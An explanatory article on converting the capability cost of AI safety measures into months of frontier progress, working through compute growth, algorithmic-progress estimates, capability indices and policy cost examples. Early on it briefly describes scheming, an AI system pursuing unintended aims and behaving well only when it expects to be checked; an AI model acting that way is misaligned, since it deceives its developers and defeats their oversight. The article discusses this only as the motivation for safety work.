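# Converting capability penalties into months of frontier AI progress

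## What a capability penalty is and how it is turned into months

A capability penalty is what an AI developer gives up by choosing a safer way to build a model. The model may perform worse, cost more or arrive later. Researchers report these penalties in units that nobody can compare directly, such as points on a mathematics test or hours on a cluster of chips, while a company that competes on release dates mostly wants to know about time. To convert a penalty into months, one estimates how long the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at a given date, takes to improve by the same amount.

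Suppose researchers at an AI company propose a change to training that is meant to prevent scheming. An AI system schemes when it pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them, for instance by behaving well only when it expects to be checked. The researchers warn that the change carries a 10 percent capability penalty. The company can't yet tell how far behind this would put it, because "10 percent" could mean several things, and depending on which is meant, the delay could be anywhere from about two weeks to most of a year.

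### Four forms of penalty

The developer might spend what it planned and get a model with a lower score, or it might insist on the original score and pay for more training to reach it. These are often two ways of measuring the same loss, since a developer can usually recover some of the lost score by training longer.

A penalty can also apply when the model is used. The model is as good as it would have been, but each answer takes more computation, perhaps because the model has to write out its reasoning at length or because a second model checks the output. Sometimes the only penalty is a delay, because the company holds back the training run for a few weeks while it finishes its safety work and gets the same model later.

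The word "tax" has covered all of this from early on. Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The published version of the talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), describes a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent. The tax is what is given up by insisting on the former. Yudkowsky had already described it in terms of calendar time in a 2017 essay, "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", which is on the reading list under the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry, which treats "safety tax" as a synonym, includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money.

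Economists have used the term more narrowly. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) define a safety tax as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one, crediting Christiano. In their model of competing developers, the size of the tax depends on a single parameter, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by one percent. That parameter can be negative, as in their example of self-driving cars, where safety and commercial performance rise together because few people will buy an unsafe car.

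### From a loss of capability to a factor of compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number the trained model uses to answer. Training compute alone is a poor guide to capability across years, because developers keep finding better methods and data, so the same number of operations can produce a more capable model each year. The research group Epoch AI explains in its Gradient Updates newsletter that researchers therefore often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer that doubles its training compute and triples the efficiency of its methods has six times as much effective compute as before.

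A safety choice that hurts capability does the reverse. It divides effective compute by some number, and the task is to find that number. The standard way to do it comes from work on improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, and ran into the problem that a 5 percent improvement on one test may reflect a much greater gain than 5 percent on another. They translated every improvement into training compute, in four steps:

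1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, without the technique, and measure its performance.
2. Train with the same compute C, add the technique, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the better result.
4. Divide. C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

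A loss is calculated the same way, but the compute-equivalent gain is below 1. Suppose a model with the safety change, trained with compute C, performs only as well as an ordinary model trained with C/1.5. Its compute-equivalent gain is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The penalty factor, P, is the inverse of this, 1.5.

This calculation finds how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to do equally badly. "Penalty factor" properly means how much more compute the safer recipe needs to get back to the original score, which is also the more useful number for a developer. The two numbers are equal if the safety change shifts the whole curve of capability against compute sideways by a fixed ratio. Epoch AI draws software progress as a parallel shift of this kind, but warns that the picture is too simple because the slope can also change. If the safer recipe has a flatter curve, the developer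 will need more than 1.5 times the compute to recover the original score. If the curve levels off below that score, no amount of compute will recover it.

A penalty factor also depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one technique, further training on carefully cleaned scientific text, was worth a factor of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. Losses should be similarly uneven. Their figures are rough, since they ran no experiments of their own and in many cases could get only a lower bound from other people's results.

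One entry on their list, OpenAI's InstructGPT, is itself a kind of alignment work. It was a language model given further training on human demonstrations and preferences. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 3,900 on following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many more. So a change that makes a model behave more as people want can have a penalty factor below 1. The formulas below then give a negative number of months, meaning the developer is ahead.

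Extra compute per answer is harder to convert into months. Davidson and colleagues list it in a separate column. Asking a model to reason step by step was worth more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks and required no extra training, but it made each answer about ten times as expensive. A verifier that picked the best of 100 candidate solutions was worth a factor above 26 on a mathematics benchmark, at about 200 times the inference cost. Such costs matter little to someone who wants to demonstrate a capability once, but a lot to a company with many users. A penalty in inference compute can't be converted into months until somebody measures how much training compute would have the same effect.

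### Two formulas

For a penalty factor P, with effective compute at the frontier growing G-fold each year:

months = 12 × ln P / ln G

The developer has 1/P of the effective compute it would have had at the frontier. The frontier was at that level t years ago, where G^t = P. A logarithm is the exponent that turns a fixed base into a given number, so t is the logarithm of P to base G, which equals ln P / ln G. Multiplying t by 12 gives months.

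If G is set at 10 to keep the arithmetic simple, a penalty factor of 1.5 puts a developer 2.1 months behind. A second safety change with the same factor brings the total factor to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the lag to 4.2 months. The lags add because, under steady growth, the frontier takes as long to go from 1 unit of effective compute to 1.5 as from 1,000 to 1,500, so the developer's starting size doesn't affect the lag. For the same reason, a small percentage error in a large penalty factor changes the lag only slightly. A factor of 10 gives a lag of 12 months and a factor of 11 gives 12.5, so the extra 10 percent adds half a month, as it would for a developer with no other penalty.

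Where a capability index rises along a straight line, no logarithm is needed. For a loss of D points on an index that rises S points a year:

months = 12 × D / S

The most important index here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, a one-point penalty equals about 26 days of frontier progress.

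Epoch AI's table of scores allows a quick check of the formula on a gap unrelated to safety. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, when the highest score in the table was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The formula converts that 5.2-point gap into 4.4 months. The first model in the table to score above 157.3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in early March, also 4.4 months earlier. A match this close can't be counted on, because Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 alone is about five points wide, which is equivalent to about four months.

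Forum users already make this conversion informally. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used a related index for Anthropic's models and interpreted gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points, between versions that seemed to share an underlying model, as three weeks of progress. The trend for Anthropic's models on that index was 29 points a year. At 14 points a year, the same gap would be six weeks, so a number of weeks means little without the rate of progress used to calculate it.

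The other common yardstick is the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (full account in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). That is about twice the pace that Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) gave when they helped introduce the measure.

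Time horizons grow exponentially, as effective compute does, so the logarithmic formula applies with the ratio of two horizons in place of P. A doubling every 3.6 months comes to almost exactly tenfold a year. However, equal ratios of horizon don't always take equal effort. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes. Ziegler and colleagues put the best models at about 50 minutes in early 2025, so the flat range distorts comparisons among older or weaker models more than comparisons at today's frontier.

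The figures below convert the developer's "10 percent" into months, assuming tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, a gain of 14 ECI points a year and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months.

| What the 10 percent (or 10 points) refers to | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more training compute for the same capability | 12 × ln 1.1 / ln 10 | 0.50 |
| 10% less effective compute from the same budget | 12 × ln (1/0.9) / ln 10 | 0.55 |
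| A time horizon 10% shorter | 12 × ln (1/0.9) / ln 10.08 | 0.55 |
| A project of six months that takes 10% longer | 6 × 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A loss of 10 points on the ECI | 12 × 10 / 14 | 8.6 |
| A 10% lower score on one benchmark | needs the yearly rise on that benchmark | open |
| 10% more compute per answer | needs the exchange rate with training compute | open |

The table deliberately has no entry for ten percent of an ECI score. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences in points are meaningful, not percentages of a score.

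If both trends hold, the two formulas can also be used to convert index points into training compute. At 14 points and a factor of 10 in compute per year, 10 percent more training compute corresponds to about 0.6 of a point, which is far smaller than the uncertainty on any single model's score. A developer would therefore need to run controlled comparisons, with and without a safety change, to find out whether the change increases the training compute needed for the same capability by 10 percent. The finished model's index score is too imprecise to show this.

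### Three things that "months" can mean

All of these conversions produce a lag behind the frontier trend, meaning how long ago the frontier was as capable as the penalised model is now. Readers often misinterpret this number.

Readers may mistake the lag for the time the same developer needs to recover the loss, which depends on the developer's own resources. For example, a penalty factor of 1.5 may correspond to a lag of 2.1 months, but a developer whose effective compute grows only fivefold a year needs 3.0 months to regain the level it gave up. A developer with a fixed cluster of chips and a planned training run of 90 days could extend the run to 135 days and lose a month and a half. With spare chips and enough money, it might lose no time. Regaining the old level also doesn't mean catching up with the frontier, which will have moved in the meantime.

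Or they may take it for the delay to some future milestone, such as the full automation of AI research. That delay depends on what other work continues in the meantime. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote about pacing AI development, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project ran the measures through their model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the model, a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The company's other research continues during those six weeks. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay, but even several times that figure would be a fraction of six weeks. On these numbers, anyone who takes "six weeks late" to mean "six weeks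 more before the dangerous models arrive" overestimates the delay by a factor of more than ten.

### Level penalties and growth penalties

A level penalty is a one-off loss that puts a developer behind by a fixed amount without changing its later rate of progress. A growth penalty lowers that rate, so the lag widens every month.

Suppose the penalty slows the developer's progress by 10 percent, so that its models gain 12.6 ECI points a year while the frontier gains 14. After one year it is 1.4 points behind, or 1.2 months, and after three years it is 3.6 months behind. The lag after t years is 12 × t × (1 − S′/S) months, where S′ is the developer's slower pace and S is the frontier's. The same formula works for effective compute, with ln G′ and ln G in place of S′ and S. The developer that needs 10 percent more training compute for every model always lags by half a month, so the growth penalty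 causes a smaller lag for the first five months and a larger one after that.

The developer uses an extra 10 percent of training compute on each new model, but the delay doesn't accumulate as long as the factor stays at 1.1. Each model is half a month behind where it would have been.

A recurring penalty does accumulate when it slows the work that leads to the next model. Amodei also proposed that companies wait before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the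 same group's model and found that the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The short waits add up to a longer delay for later milestones. The agreement between the two results is weak support, though, because both come from the same model.

A penalty that looks like a level penalty in the laboratory can also turn out to be a growth penalty at full size, if the penalty factor rises with the scale of training. Epoch AI describes an example unrelated to safety, an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At tenfold yearly growth, a developer that had kept the LSTM for safety reasons would have seen its lag grow from 9.6 months to 17 as it trained larger models. Nobody can tell from a single small experiment whether a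 safety change behaves like this. Finding out takes runs at two or more sizes, preferably including one close to the size the developer plans to build.

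## A doubled training-compute requirement

Suppose a safety change doubles the training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, so the penalty factor P is 2. For instance, a company might choose a model design whose inner workings are easier to inspect but which takes twice as many operations to train to the same standard. Lags add when penalty factors multiply, so the lag for a doubling also gives the lag for other factors. A factor of 4 is two doublings and gives twice the lag, while a factor of 1.41 gives about half.

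There are two ways to convert the factor into months. The logarithmic formula uses the yearly growth of effective compute, G, and gives 3.1 months when G is estimated by multiplying the growth in training compute by the improvement in methods. The other way, which doesn't need G, is to estimate how much capability a doubling of compute adds and divide that by the frontier's yearly gain in capability. This gives 2.5 months.

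### Multiplying the growth rates

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on November 5, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found 4- to 5-fold annual growth, and closer to 4-fold for frontier models since 2018.

Methods are commonly estimated to improve 3-fold a year, meaning that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year. In a 2024 study of 231 language models, Epoch AI found a rate close to this. The compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year.

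G = 5 × 3 = 15

months = 12 × ln 2 / ln 15 = 12 × 0.693 / 2.708 = 3.1

A frontier developer that accepts the penalty and changes nothing else therefore releases a model about as good as the best models from three months earlier.

Uncertainty about compute growth hardly affects the lag, which is 3.3 months at 4-fold growth and 2.9 at 6-fold. Uncertainty about the algorithmic rate matters more, since estimates of it differ far more widely. Even within the 2024 study, the 95 percent interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, which translates into a lag of 2.5 to 3.8 months. The study also left out gains from stages of training after pretraining, so the 3-fold algorithmic rate may well be too slow, and the 3.1-month lag too long.

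It is less clear that the 5-fold figure still describes what developers are doing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a footnote that there is little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later-stage training of a smaller model. Epoch AI's newsletter reported in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

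So the 5-fold figure is a trend line through six years of models and may be badly wrong for any one year. This matters less for the conversion than it seems to, because if capability kept rising while training compute grew slowly, methods and data must have improved faster than usual. The errors in the two factors could offset each other, leaving their product of 15 about right.

### How chips and spending make up the compute term

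Training compute grows because developers use more chips, use faster chips and train for longer. Epoch AI separated these factors for 63 frontier models released since 2018. Each year, the chips ran 1.41 times as fast as the year before, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. The three factors multiply to 3.6, a little below the 4.2 Epoch AI gets by measuring training compute directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Among models with data on all three, the product is 4.3.

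On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Alone, the growth in the number of chips would have doubled training compute in 16 months, longer runs in 20 months, and faster chips in two years. Together they doubled it in about six months. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the 5 largest models at any time instead of the 10 largest, the share due to the number of chips rose to nearly half.

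The same growth can be split into higher spending and better chip performance per dollar. The cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year on Epoch AI's dashboard, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. These multiply to 5.2, close to the 5-fold annual growth in training compute, though the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. On this split, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better performance per dollar for the rest.

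Estimates of growth in chip supply are below 5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The world's stock of AI computing power about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of 3.3-fold a year.

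The leading companies have increased their compute faster than the world has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, which is about 4-fold growth a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

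Training compute grows 5-fold a year while the stock of chips only triples, because runs have become longer and the leading developers have taken a larger share of the world's chips. That share can still grow, since Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of what was operating at the end of 2025. But neither trend can continue indefinitely, and if training compute only tripled each year, as the stock of chips does, a doubled requirement would equal 3.8 months of progress.

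### Measuring the loss on a capability scale

The second calculation needs no growth rate for compute or for algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, from which Epoch AI later developed the ECI. They then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is the model's capability and F is the number of operations used to train it. The slope k determines how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor. The term b represents the quality of the methods and data, so it rises over time as developers improve them. Doubling F adds k × ln 2 to C, regardless of the starting value of F, and a penalty factor of 2 subtracts the same amount.

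k is hard to estimate because developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so a line fitted through all models can't separate the two effects. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes that one company had trained with the same recipe. Within such a family, b stays the same and the slope of capability against compute is k. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168.

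loss = 0.168 × ln 2 = 0.116 units

The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

months = 12 × 0.116 / 0.55 = 2.5

The 95 percent interval for the frontier's pace, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives 3.1 to 2.1 months.

Using a single pace of progress may be wrong. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line that could bend once, the bend fell in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. By those figures, the same doubling was worth 4.0 months before the bend and is worth 2.0 months after it, because the capability lost is the same but the frontier now advances about twice as fast.

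The evidence for the bend was weak when it was published. The speed-up was 1.95-fold, just under the paper's 2-fold threshold for counting one as real, and the method detected a speed-up 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Later models' ECI scores provide a check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on the original scale and exactly 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 and exactly 150, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points. By that conversion, OpenAI's o3 should score 146.7, and Epoch AI lists it at 147.1. A doubling of compute equals 2.8 ECI points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is 2.4 months, which falls between the estimate for the whole period and the estimate for the faster period.

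The choice of k matters about as much as the choice of pace:

| Slope k | Months at 0.55 units a year | Months at 0.689 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.168 (average) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 3.0 | 2.4 |

A lower k gives a shorter lag because compute then contributes less to capability, so a developer loses less by having half as much. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 slope least. It would mean that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 20-fold a year, much faster than most other estimates. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, could explain this, but as far as they know Meta didn't distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models. They kept the family in because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, k would be 0.19 and the lag 2.9 months.

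These estimates depend on twelve models from one company, Meta, all far below today's frontier. The largest, Llama 3.1-405B, scores 129 on the ECI, against 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If newer methods also make better use of large amounts of compute, k is higher at the frontier than it was for Meta's models, and a doubling is equivalent to more months of progress than the table shows. Ho and colleagues assumed that k stays the same at all sizes because they didn't have the data to test it.

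The estimates of 3.1 and 2.5 months differ mainly because they imply different rates of algorithmic progress. The first calculation multiplies the growth rates to get a 15-fold yearly increase in effective compute. In the second, a pace of 0.55 units a year with k at 0.168 implies an increase of e^(0.55/0.168), or 26-fold. Ho and colleagues also estimated that b rises at the frontier by 0.297 units a year, which corresponds to about 6-fold algorithmic progress. The remaining 0.253 units correspond to about 4.5-fold growth in training compute. The first calculation uses a similar figure for compute, 5-fold, but only 3-fold for algorithmic progress. Replacing that 3 with 6 raises G to 30 and lowers the first estimate to 2.4 months.

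This split is approximate because the two slopes come from slightly different sets of models. The agreement about compute is also less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI's staff collected the data for both. The capability estimate still adds new information, since it could easily have been half a month or a year, but it came within a few weeks of a figure that can be calculated without benchmark scores.

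### What is allowed to make up the loss

People who convert a factor of 2 into time sometimes get much longer answers than three months. Usually they have counted only some of the things that make models better. The formula is the same in each case and only the growth rate changes:

| What makes up the loss | Yearly factor | Months to make up a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More compute and better methods | 15 | 3.1 |
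| More compute alone | 5 | 5.2 |
| Better methods and better chips, on a fixed budget | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Better methods alone | 3 | 7.6 |
| Better chips alone, on a fixed budget | 1.49 | 21 |

The lag behind the frontier is 3.1 months, because the frontier benefits from both more compute and better methods. The 5.2 months is how long frontier training compute takes to double, so the largest training runs were half their current size 5.2 months ago. A developer would have to wait that long only if its compute grew as fast as everyone else's and its methods never improved, and no such developer exists. Quoting 5.2 months as the lag overstates it by two thirds.

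The 7.6-month figure applies to a developer with a fixed set of chips and a fixed length of run, such as a university laboratory, which can reach its original target once better methods have halved the compute required. The two waiting times combine by their reciprocals: 1/5.2 + 1/7.6 = 1/3.1. Leaving out either source of progress therefore lengthens the estimated wait.

With better chips alone, the same money buys twice as much computation after 21 months, or 1.7 years. This follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. The estimate's 90 percent interval, 36 to 66 percent, gives 16 to 27 months. An older figure of 35 percent a year, which Epoch AI used in a study of training times, would give 28 months. A developer with a fixed budget would normally get better methods as well as better chips, so 5.6 months is a more realistic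 figure for that developer.

The gains behind the 49 percent average also arrived unevenly. Performance per dollar rose by 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Doubling would take twelve years at the slower pace and twelve months at the faster one. A developer that replaces its H100 chips with Nvidia's GB300 gets 2.3 times the performance per dollar in a single purchase, which offsets the penalty. A developer that has just bought GB300s may have to wait for the next generation of chips to get a similar gain.

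These are purchase prices and theoretical peak speeds, but many developers rent their chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent during the year because supply was tight. A developer renting the same type of chip on a fixed budget would have gotten fewer hours by the end of that period, even though the chips on sale were getting better.

### Paying in money or in time

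A developer that can get twice as many chips can still train the model on schedule and to the planned standard, but the run costs about twice as much. Training costs at the frontier are growing 3.5-fold a year, so the developer pays today what a frontier run would otherwise cost 6.6 months from now.

Large developers sometimes make up a shortage like this by paying for more compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year, which was more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025 and possibly well above the usual rate. Leading developers seem to have access to the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as its test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of frontier compute.

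Chips are harder to get. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI, and a new gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A developer that has no spare capacity and can't rent any from another company has to give up something other than money.

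A developer could train for twice as long on the chips it has, which delays the model by the length of the planned run. This only works for fairly short runs. Methods and chips improve during a run, so beyond a certain length a developer gets a better model by starting later with the improved ones. Epoch AI puts that limit at around nine months, with a range of about 6 to 14, and expects frontier runs to reach it in about 2027. Doubling a planned six-month run would take it to 12 months, well past the nine-month estimate.

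The developer could take chips away from other work. If those chips were serving customers, the developer again pays in money, through lost sales. If they were running research experiments, the penalty may slow work on later models, which would turn a level penalty into a growth penalty.

A developer could instead wait for more chips. If its compute grows 4-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, it will have twice as much after six months. If its algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, its effective compute grows 12-fold a year and it can reach the original target after 3.3 months.

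The remaining choice is to release the weaker model on time, about three months behind the frontier. A developer with plenty of chips and one with none to spare can therefore report very different delays for the same safety change, and both can be correct. It is more useful to publish a penalty factor than a delay, because other developers can convert the factor using their own growth rates. A delay is of little use to them unless they know how many chips were available.

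### One percent of the training bill

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated what American safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would cost AI developers. These laws require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help attack infrastructure or make biological weapons.

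Alexander bases his estimate of testing costs on two nonprofits that already run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he guesses are $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits and technology that reports where chips are.

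If 1 percent of the budget no longer buys compute, the penalty factor is about 1.01.

months = 12 × ln 1.01 / ln 15 = 0.044

That is 1.3 days. The capability fit, at 0.55 units a year, gives 1.1 days. The growth-rate formula gives 2.7 days for two percent.

Alexander uses the estimate to argue that such laws are too small to affect the race with China. He says the United States has ten times China's computing power. If training costs rise by 2 percent, a country that could have trained a model 10 times the size of China's best can still train one 9.8 times the size. He equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of progress, longer than the 10 months implied by 15-fold growth. At his rate, a 1 percent increase in training costs would mean a delay of between a day and a half and three days, so his conclusion holds at either rate.

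He then compares the laws with chip exports. Citing projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he argues that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. A fall from 10 to 2 is a factor of 5, which equals 7.1 months at 15-fold growth and would be more than 150 times the loss from the 1 percent. The comparison is rough because the projections cover the computing power each country adds in a year, and a country doesn't put all of that into its largest training run.

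Alexander also concedes that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules, which could decide a close race. This is a fair concession, because ten rules that each add 10 percent multiply to a factor of 2.6, or 4.2 months. He thinks it is too early to tell whether safety rules would even slow the United States relative to China, because some, such as rules on data-centre security, also make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models.

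The weakest number in the estimate is the cost of training GPT-6. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, which makes $25 billion to $75 billion for one model look far too high. If the training run cost $2.5 billion instead, the $25 million of testing would be 1 percent of that, and the same tenfold allowance for everything else would bring the total to 10 percent, or about 13 days. But testing costs may stay roughly fixed while training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and the percentage would then shrink with each new model.

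The 1 percent also counts delay as if it were money. A company can cover a higher bill by raising more money, but it can't recover the days a finished model spends waiting for approval. A rule that held up every release by two weeks would cause about ten times the delay that 1 percent of the training bill implies.

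## Disputed rates of algorithmic progress and what they do to the answer

The 3.1-month lag for a doubled compute requirement assumes 3-fold algorithmic progress a year, which is the most disputed number in the calculation. Estimates published since 2024 range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because researchers use different data and measure different things.

The dispute changes the answer less than its size suggests. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, the lag is 4.0 months at the lowest of these rates and 1.5 months at the highest. A worse problem is that some methods become more efficient relative to older ones as developers train larger models, which the formula assumes doesn't happen.

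### Estimates from released models

The 3-fold figure goes back to Epoch AI's 2024 study, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from. They added the year to the equation, so that a later model counts as having more parameters and text than it really has, and fitted it to the data to estimate how fast that difference grows. They compared about 90 versions of the equation and chose the one that gives the 8-month halving time.

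This method assumes that every developer has software of the same quality in any given year, which is clearly wrong. Anson Ho, the study's first author, acknowledged this in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 and called the criticism potentially devastating. Parker Whitfill, who raised it, thinks true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho also gave a new 95 percent interval, from updated data, of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The lag would be 4.1 months at the lower rate and 1.4 months at the higher one.

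The 6-fold rate that Ho and colleagues got from benchmark scores in 2025 is an average over three families of Llama models. The individual families give rates of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year, with intervals ranging from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The central estimate rose to 9-fold when Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable models.

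The highest estimate comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated the rate more directly, by combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on a ten-benchmark index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, he picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute needed to reach that level fell.

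The median of these slopes is 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusts more is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. The slopes for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold slope arose partly because xAI's Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute, was the first model to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. The two releases were too close together for the difference to reflect a tenfold algorithmic improvement made between them.

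Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, objected in the comments on Scher's full post that the results were too scattered for the method to be reliable and that they depended heavily on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the second objection. Shah still thought the figures were too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and newer models use more compute on each answer, which isn't counted as training compute. But he agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress.

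After a long argument, Scher and Shah each predicted how much less compute a developer would need in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher said 20 times less and Shah about 13 times less. In the formula, those rates give lags of 1.8 and 2.0 months, a difference of about a week.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reach an estimate between these extremes in a larger study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using one benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of compute, release date and developer. Progress shared by the whole field made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first part of that period and the last, or roughly 3.4-fold a year. On a mathematics benchmark the gain was 11-fold. They also found large differences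 within companies. Even after they allowed for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Lines drawn through a handful of record-setting models, as Scher's are, will pick up some of that variation.

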